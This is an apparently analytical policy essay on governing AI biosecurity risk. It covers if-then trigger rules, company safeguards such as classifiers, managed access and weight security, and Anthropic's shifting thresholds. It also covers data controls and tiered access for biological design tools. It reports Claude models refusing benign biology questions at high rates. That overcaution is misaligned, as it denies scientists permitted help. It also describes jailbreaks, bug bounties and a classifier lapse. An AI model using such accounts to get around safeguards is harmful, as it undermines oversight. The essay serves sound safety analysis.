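A government that cannot wait for a trial of every model can still decide in advance what evidence would make it act. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, recommends an "if–then" approach to the biological risks of AI. Officials specify an observation and the response that should follow. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that this is an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. In the National Academies' scheme, the first response is often closer monitoring. For example, if someone assembles a dataset that could support a worrying capability, officials should look for models that acquire that capability.

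The same logic can be used to decide when a guardrail takes effect, and several AI companies have written thresholds of this kind for themselves. People can then argue about the standard before they know which company or product it will apply to. But the "if" is hard to word. Suppose a government decides that a doubling of novices' success would be serious. The table applies three versions of that rule to the pooled result from the 2025 trial.

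| The duty begins if | Result in the trial | Would it have begun? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence excludes "no effect" (bottom of the interval above 1) | 0.74 | No |
| The best estimate is at least a doubling | 1.42 | No |
| The evidence cannot exclude a doubling (top of the interval above 2) | 2.62 | Yes |

The rules differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the first, developers may carry on until someone demonstrates uplift. Under the third, uncertainty counts against developers, and a small trial is more likely to trigger the duty than a large one because it gives a wider interval. The third rule would therefore encourage developers to pay for good trials, but it would also penalise them if a government ran a poor one.

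A complete rule could combine a quick test with a slow one. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. Government testers give each new frontier model the written questions on which the 2025 models misled participants, with the company's filters switched off. If the model answers at least 90% correctly, including badly worded versions, the first duty begins.
2. Within 30 days the developer must run classifiers on biological requests from the public, offer the unfiltered version only through managed access, and keep the model's weights private. The government commissions a laboratory trial.
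3. If the trial excludes a doubling of success, the duty ends. If the best estimate is a doubling or more, the duty continues and outside experts must also try to defeat the classifiers. Any result in between keeps the first duty in place for a year, after which an official has to renew it with published reasons or let it expire.

In this example the early test shows only that the old trial is no longer a good guide, not that the model provides dangerous uplift. This justifies a temporary measure and a new experiment. The testers would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train models on the answers. They would also need to test the safeguards separately. In Zhang's study 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' protections, so a company could install a legally required filter and still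 do little to reduce misuse.

The choice of a doubling is a judgement about how much extra risk a society will accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one point of reference. Its forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This was a collective guess, but it at least connects a laboratory result to the harm a government wants to prevent.

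### False alarms and late alarms

A guardrail that triggers too easily will obstruct harmless work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a researcher's question about a technique for preparing patients' samples, while its predecessor and several open-weight models answered. That is only one question, but SecureBio has measured the problem more widely with 542 prompts written by specialists. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts until early November, when the figure rose to about 57%. Such refusals delay research and give scientists a reason to switch to models with fewer protections.

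Waiting for proof of harm has a different kind of cost. The proof would be an attack or an accident, and a laboratory trial can never supply it. A simple calculation shows why a government might act on less. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, *L* the expected loss if it does and nothing restrains it, *r* the share of that loss a guardrail would prevent, and *C* the cost of the guardrail. Acting is worthwhile when

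*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If the loss is a thousand times the cost and the guardrail would prevent half of it, a probability above 0.2% is enough.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows *L*, and anyone who assumes a large enough value can justify any restriction. The other terms are easier to investigate. Researchers can estimate *C* from refused questions and delayed projects. They can also test whether open-weight models give the same help. If those models do, *r* is small and a guardrail on one company's product achieves little. That possibility is a reason to compare a new model with existing models as well as with the internet alone.

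Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, argued in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* for building preventive infrastructure now, even though nobody knows how fast the technology will advance. The argument is persuasive for measures that take a long time to prepare, such as a system for checking users' identities. If a company builds that system early and leaves it switched off until the trigger occurs, it can respond faster to a real threat, and a false alarm does less harm.

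The right trigger also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer can loosen an overcautious classifier within days, so modest evidence is enough to justify adding a classifier. But it cannot recall published weights, so officials should ask for stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes a highly capable model's weights than before it offers the same model through a service it controls.

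## Company safeguards on general-purpose models

Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers already apply if–then rules to the models they run on servers they control. The rules require more protections when a model reaches the company's threshold for dangerous biological abilities, or when the company cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's framework as voluntary but adds that parts of it may also help meet legal requirements.

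### From the first test to the locked server

Developers start testing a model before release, with its safety filters off, to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, the tests included virology questions, long written tasks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and a small uplift trial. Anthropic reported the results in its *System card* (2025), a document that describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the uplift trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

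The developer also has to decide which score counts as dangerous. In a trial of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic set 80% as the threshold for a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee using the model scored 91%, but the average stayed below 80%, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the threshold had applied to the best score instead of the average, Anthropic might have had to introduce stronger protections one model earlier.

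Once a model needs protection, the developer builds several layers, because each will sometimes fail. The first is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This adds almost no computation when the model runs, but some wordings of a dangerous request will still get an answer.

Separate classifiers therefore check both the request and the answer, as a request may look harmless even when the full answer would be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 plan for its layers of safeguards. Under that plan, the classifier on answers updates its score as the model produces text, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

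Account checks provide information that a single message lacks, such as the customer's identity and institution. Other checks are too slow to run while a user waits, so Anthropic planned to run them afterwards. A small, inexpensive model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Human reviewers would take the cases that needed judgement, and engineers would retrain the classifiers on newly discovered attacks. For AI agents that operate biological software, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that higher-risk work could need extra authorisation, logging and human review.

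None of these outer layers would help if somebody stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere. Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to the weights, and to make that access temporary with as few permissions as possible. Staff would need a hardware device to prove their identity. The company would also place fake weights on its systems, so that any attempt to access them would reveal an intrusion.

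The remaining layer, managed access, relaxes the others for selected users. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a classifier should withhold from the public. Anthropic planned to vet such users on their general trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed work. More recently, it released one model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only through a limited release. This lets a company protect the public version more strictly without denying everyone the capability, but a vetting mistake can give the wrong person access to the model without those safeguards.

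### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company called the step precautionary because it had not shown that the model was dangerous, but could no longer rule out serious uplift for novices based on its tests. Of the three trigger rules compared earlier, this matches the one that applies safeguards when the developer can't rule out the danger.

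Anthropic now distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and use it | Replace scarce world-leading experts in designing and deploying a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
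| What Anthropic plans | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response |

The CB-2 test measures what the model adds to a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each new model with its latest rivals, each might seem to add little risk, even while all of them together became far more dangerous.

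Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model kept the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already generally available.

The CB-2 finding depends heavily on wording that Anthropic changed in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" the people concerned, while the current one requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic said in an August 2026 report that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give such people significant uplift, so they might well have met the old one.

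Anthropic said it changed the wording to match the threat more closely, and this reason has some merit. A model can save an expert team months of reading without supplying the rare skill that most teams lack and would need to make a new weapon. But the company narrowed the test when its models were already close to meeting the old one, and it didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

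The change in wording had less practical effect than it suggests. Crossing CB-2 would have required broader protections, some of which Anthropic was already adding, but it would not have halted a release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company could no longer be sure its newest models gave little help to sophisticated users. It therefore launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological research questions.

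### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

In February 2025, OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July 2025, it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out research tasks with some independence, as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework. As CSIS explains, OpenAI reserves that rating for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and it described the decision as precautionary. OpenAI and a competitor accepted the burden of stronger safeguards within about two months of each other, both without proof that their models had reached the relevant capability threshold.

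In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework that describes how it assesses and reduces risk in four areas. The Congressional Research Service lists these as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI also runs a managed-access programme for biodefence, the work of detecting and countering outbreaks and attacks. Like Anthropic's exemptions, the programme is meant for people developing defences, who need some of the answers that the public version withholds.

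The other large American developers also have frameworks, but with different thresholds. In the versions they published in 2025, Google DeepMind asked whether a model would give substantial help to people with low to medium resources. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which is a harder test to meet because an ability that competitors already sell would hardly count. xAI instead set a target for its safeguards, which was for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Outsiders can easily check that figure, but it does not measure how dangerous the answers are.

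Companies also differed in the evidence they gathered. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials by seven companies and found one from Anthropic but none from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The comparison is more than a year old, and the laboratory trial of novices has since covered models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Still, without human trials it is difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by the help it gives people.

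### What a small error rate means at scale

A classifier can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which contains Anthropic's newest published figures, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real user traffic. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that judged whole exchanges. The company's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), described a system that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In Anthropic's automated tests, that earlier system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's protections, from 86% to 4.4%.

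The company made these measurements itself, but they show progress in reducing costs. A developer under commercial pressure is more likely to keep a safeguard that costs little to run and rarely annoys customers.

A classifier that wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless requests can still produce far more false alarms than correct flags, because companies receive an enormous number of requests and very few are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of which are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. A second, slower model then rechecks everything flagged. It keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful requests and clears 98% of the false alarms.

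| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.5 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 530 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 9 | About 100 | About 1 in 12 |

Reading everything the classifier flagged, at five minutes per item, would take people more than 400 hours a day, or about 52 full-time reviewers. Roughly one item in every 530 would be a real case. Reviewers who see so few real cases soon stop expecting to find any, and they may dismiss one when it comes. The second check cuts the reading to about nine hours a day, but it also keeps one more harmful request from reaching human review every two days, on average.

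The table also shows why a flag should have different consequences at different stages. At odds of 1 in 530, an automatic refusal may be reasonable because a harmless user loses only a few minutes. Closing an account or reporting the user to the police on the same evidence would be wrong almost every time. Those steps need a pattern of conduct and a person's judgement.

Tightening the classifier can stop only a few more harmful requests while blocking many more harmless ones. If engineers raised the catch rate from 95% to 99% and false alarms rose tenfold to 0.5%, the company would stop 0.4 more harmful requests a day, or about three a week, but wrongly refuse another 45,000 harmless ones a day. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm a single answer could do, which is why developers concentrate on requests with catastrophic potential.

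False alarms mostly affect biologists, because their harmless questions can resemble dangerous ones. If all 5,000 false alarms in the example fell on 100,000 daily requests about biology, 5% of those requests would fail, and a researcher who asked 20 questions a day would be wrongly refused about once a day. This is how Anthropic can report a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic while SecureBio found that one of Anthropic's models still declined about 43% of benign prompts written by specialists. SecureBio chose prompts from sensitive areas of biology, while Anthropic's figure includes requests about things like recipes and spreadsheets. A company that publishes only the average doesn't show how often its models refuse scientists. It would be more useful for companies to publish refusal rates for professional biologists and give them a way to appeal.

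Managed access can spare some researchers from having their work interrupted by filters, since a company can switch off the filter for a virologist it has already checked. It will help well-known institutes sooner than students or small laboratories in poor countries, because the institutes can more easily prove who they are.

### How people check the safeguards

The company's own staff do the first red-teaming. They have the best access, know how the classifiers work, and can test a fix the same day. But they work for the business that wants to release the model and may overlook the same risks it does, so companies also bring in outside experts.

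A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw. OpenAI's most recent competition on biology offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biosafety protections, according to the Congressional Research Service. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many dangerous questions, so it is much more serious than an isolated lapse. A successful entry proves that a weakness exists and gives engineers something to fix. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence, because the protections may be strong or few skilled people may have thought the money worth the effort. Anthropic also runs bounties, and for later, more capable models it aims to have an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined.

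Companies publish some of the results in system cards, but they choose the tests and write the cards themselves. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its protections as well as its models. Outside reviewers can see less redacted versions of these reports and publish their disagreements. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first report, but that part covered AI systems automating research and development, not biology.

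Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Reaching either biological threshold does not trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, can also request a review, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so by mid-August 2026.

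An error that Anthropic disclosed that month shows why such a review should check the platforms contractors use as well as the public version. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Red-teamers attacking the public version could have missed the problem for all eleven months, because the classifiers were running there.

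Anthropic later had a model search the exchanges, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all of them came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, but it admitted that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed. It also corrected its February assessment of the biological risk from "very low" to "low".

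Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. But Anthropic itself ran the filter, missed the fault, searched for the damage and judged the result. An auditor could have asked much earlier which systems had the classifier switched on. Answering that question requires access to the company's infrastructure more than expertise in biology.

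### What Anthropic disclosed about working scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic published five case studies of people who had used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It did not name the people, their institutions or their countries. It described the users as "working scientists" and wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm". Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous, and two involved toxins that might lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic closed accounts after its investigations, but one operator returned within days.

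Anthropic presented the five cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" were using its models for work with both peaceful and harmful applications, not as evidence of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in that category, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the five cases because the company did not publish identifying details. Publishing them could have harmed scientists who may have done nothing wrong.

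In the disclosure, Anthropic reported that its classifiers reliably blocked the material they were designed to block. Much of the toxin research still passed through because the company had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to judge a specialist's work on new compounds. Stricter classifiers would have stopped people looking for painkillers as well as anyone looking for a poison, because their technical questions can be identical at that level.

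Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard for advanced biology. It wants companies to offer such abilities through managed access, with checks on the user's account and institution and enough stored data to notice misuse. The conclusion is sound but incomplete. Intent is easier to judge from a person's history than from one question, but several of these scientists had the backing of credible institutions, so a check that confirmed only a real name and laboratory might have admitted them. Someone would still have to decide which institutions and projects to trust, and a private company is poorly placed to make that decision about foreign governments' research.

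Storing conversations can also conflict with users' need for confidentiality. Scientists may not want an AI company to keep their unpublished ideas, and a hospital or drug company may have contracts that forbid it. An AI company that deletes all conversations immediately protects confidentiality but cannot later look for patterns across them. AI companies could keep records of only the riskiest work, for a short period, and limit who may read them.

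### Who holds a company to its own threshold

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require to keep risk acceptable. It also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not provide those protections, which could have been very expensive. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

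The rewritten policy still commits Anthropic to biological safeguards at least as robust as ASL-3 for models that reach CB-1, but it weakens the consequence of falling short. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only when it has a significant lead with a "highly capable" model, or when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It defines "highly capable" by the ability to automate AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would trigger neither commitment. The company says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

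Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a promise to pause alone could leave the world less safe. It reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument is persuasive when rivals are close behind and would not pause too, but any company in a race could use it to excuse almost any risk. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

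The second argument, that detailed rules become outdated, is familiar and plausible. Anthropic found that a fixed list of protections for future models was "overly rigid", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Its first policy called for evaluations every three months. The company once finished three days late because staff wanted to get better performance out of the model, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

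But a company that is free to improve a test can also lower the standard. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to withstand attacks by any sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people an unprotected model. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply. Other changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it began to require public notice of redactions.

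Anthropic revises the policy unusually often by the standards of public rule-making. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose each change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. A new version can take effect on the day it is published, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic publishes a log of the differences between versions, so critics can see what changed.

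If Anthropic breaches its own policy, the consequences are mostly internal, and no one can fine it for breaking the policy itself. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, correct confirmed problems and protect those who report them. The board is told about serious cases, and the public may be told too. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were correct.

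The remaining penalty for withdrawing a commitment is damage to the company's reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company that has withdrawn one commitment will find it harder to persuade anyone to rely on the next. But the loss of trust did not restore the old policy, and customers may care more about a model's price and quality.

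Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that flexible standards leave room for developers to disagree about what counts as a good assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate, and it proposed legislation in June 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported growing calls for the government to review new models itself, replacing voluntary consultation. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the most powerful models are "being reviewed for high-end national security risks". A government reviewer could leave the design of classifiers to the companies, which understand them best, and take over deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold,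 which each company now decides for its own models.

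## Biological design tools: restricted data and managed access

Anthropic and OpenAI can filter their chatbots' output because they run the models on their own servers and users type requests in ordinary language. Most biological design tools differ on both points. Scientists often run them on their own machines, and the input may be a protein sequence or a three-dimensional structure, which reveals little about the purpose of the work.

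Even if a developer keeps a design tool on a server, its output is hard to filter. The filter would have to predict what a newly designed protein or genome does, and *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet do this reliably. Comparing a design with a list of known threats is also a weak test when the tool exists to produce something new. The paper proposes checking users instead, in three tiers inspired by banks' identity checks against money laundering.

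### How many tools have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Universities built most of them. Most are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. About one in five is an adapted version of an existing model. Developers had published the code for running 58% of the models, the training data for 46% and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API.

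Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, found a documented safeguard in 3.2% of the models. The share was 95% among frontier language models and 1.4%, or about 17 tools, among all the others. Many of the more than a thousand tools without a documented safeguard would be of little use to an attacker and need none. Epoch AI used language models to read most of the papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the software reported, but they could have missed any that the software overlooked or that developers never wrote down.

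Toby Webster and co-authors produced the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* in 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 advanced ones more closely for what each could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated "Red" for high concern, 15 were rated "Amber", meaning that they deserved a case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, told a seminar in January that more than 60% of the Red tools were open source.

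Because the assessors picked the 57 tools for their advanced abilities, the rate among ordinary tools is probably much lower than the 23% they found. A government could therefore concentrate on a few dozen tools and leave a thousand others alone. But a rule about future releases would come too late for most of the Red tools, since their code is already public.

Picking out the few dozen is harder than for chatbots. Some governments use the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of danger, but *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the British AI policy institute GovAI, called it an open question whether this works for biology. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, suggested two triggers: training on very large amounts of biological data with, for example, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or training with less computation on especially sensitive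 data. The biology-specific models for which Epoch AI had figures reached only about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the first trigger. Epoch AI also thought that progress in these models depended more on the supply of good data than on computation, which makes the second trigger more useful.

### What Evo 2 left out

Some developers have already excluded sensitive data from training voluntarily. Evo 2, a language model for DNA from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to limit how much the model could help someone design a dangerous virus while keeping it useful for the rest of biology.

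The developers' tests suggest that the exclusion had the intended effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reported that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, meaning how well a virus with a given genetic change would function and reproduce. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, also noticeably reduced its performance on tasks about viruses. These results are better evidence than expert opinion that dangerous abilities depend partly on particular data. They also show that excluding the data leaves scientists with a poor tool for anticipating the next variant of a human virus.

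Such an exclusion may not last once a model's weights are public, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

It is also unclear how much a model can learn about human viruses from other organisms. All living things share ancestry, so patterns in one genome may carry over to another. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that restricting viral data would accomplish little if a model could learn the same ability from data on distant species. For now the transfer seems limited. NTI reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases unlike their training data, and that purpose-built tools outperform them on specific tasks. Evo 2's makers are therefore limited in what they could achieve alone, since somebody else can train a small specialised tool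 on any viral data that remain public.

### Five levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore control the most sensitive data before any developer can train on them. They reason that computers and code are now widely available, while new data on pathogens are expensive to produce and require expertise. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls of some kind at a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering.

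The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, and a harmless experiment could produce data with a high BDL.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
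| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, limits on download volume, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
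| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use | A secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known forms | Screening in advance | The same environment, with stricter identity checks and records |

In a secure research environment, scientists send code to the data instead of downloading it, and reviewers check the results before anything leaves. Medical researchers in England and the United States already study patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also prevent scientists from taking away the weights of models trained there, so restricting the data would in effect restrict the models too. But nobody has yet run such a system for large-scale AI training, which would need far more computing power than most medical studies. Some of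 the other measures are also immature. For example, hidden marks in the data may not survive editing.

Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest controls on functional data, which link a change in a virus to what the virus then does, because they think genetic sequences alone reveal too little. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. Several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will protect the wrong data. They say the framework would then need revision.

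### Who would administer the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They do not want the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to run the system permanently, because it is the world's largest funder of basic research and would be overseeing scientists it pays. If Congress is slow to act, they would have the NIH write a first version of the rules. Those rules would probably apply only to scientists the NIH funds, while the Board's rules would also bind private companies.

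If a laboratory planned a large study of how variants of a human virus respond to antibodies, the lead scientist would assign a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of study. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The proposal includes the deadline and the appeal because NIH committees can take months over requests for human genetic data, and their refusals are difficult or impossible to challenge.

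The Board would regularly revisit the details and could move a type of data to another level without a new statute, which gives the scheme the inner loop of agile governance. The proposal is less complete on enforcement because it includes no penalty for a scientist who misclassifies a dataset or publishes restricted data.

It also has a drafting problem. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people answer such questions differently. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace the phrase with objective lists of viral families, kinds of data and quantities, which is the hardest part of the work and has not yet been done.

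### The objection from open science

Biologists share data so that others can check their results, combine the data with their own, or find uses for it that nobody had thought of. In an epidemic, sharing sequences a few days late can delay tests and vaccines. Access rules also tend to expand, and a committee blamed for leaks but never for missed discoveries will lean towards refusing access.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that only a narrow class of data would face any control, and most biological data would stay at BDL-0. The rules would cover only newly created data, and officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. They add that the controls could also help open science, because developers could publish a model with less worry if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to get.

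The reply is convincing for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where the data are scarce and the link to harm is fairly direct. It is weaker for BDL-1, which could include new sequences from any virus that infects a eukaryote. Although that is a small part of biology, it covers a large part of virology, including research on diseases of cassava or honeybees. Restricting these data would also bring little benefit, because developers can already use public sequences to teach a model what viruses generally look like. A government could start with the top two levels and add the lower ones only if experiments showed that new data of those kinds made models noticeably more capable.

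Any such rule also needs other countries to adopt similar ones, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. The paper acknowledges this and cites the Human Genome Project as a case where countries agreed on how to share data. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because that agreement was to release data, and a country gains less from joining an agreement to withhold it.

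### Access to the finished tool

The other approach is to control who gets access to a tool after it is built. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats this as complementary to the data levels. NTI's 2023 report left access to design tools for further research. Carter and Butchello (2026) then developed this approach for NTI in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drawing on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and an online workshop.

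Carter and Butchello's framework considers a tool's danger separately from the kind of access a person receives. It applies lighter checks to API users than to people who want the full model (its code, training data and weights), because an API leaves the host in control.

| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
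| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

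A developer sets a tool's level by assessing how much it could contribute to listed kinds of misuse. The level can rise if the tool was trained or validated on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. The level 2 example is similar in breadth to Evo 2. The framework would require anyone who wanted to download such a model to first show a connection to a suitable institution or group.

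The developer of the level 1 tool, which predicts protein interactions, can put everything online under an ordinary open-source licence. A student can then download it without giving a name.

If a vaccine team wanted its own copy of the tool at level 4, the developer would first confirm the applicant's affiliation and an email address or phone number. It would then do a stronger identity check, perhaps by video call or government identification, and look for publications or other signs that the applicant belonged to the scientific community. It would also ask for documents about the project, such as a grant, and might contact a colleague who knew the plans. The licence would forbid the team to share the model. If the team could do its work through an API, it would need a good reason for access but would not have to document a specific project, and the host could ask about an unusual number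 or pattern of requests.

These checks would stop an impulsive person with no scientific standing. They would do less against a scientist with a real post and a plausible project, the kind of user Anthropic described in its September case studies. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents SecureBio's test of how models answer biological questions, notes that users may share or fake their credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise staff, and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

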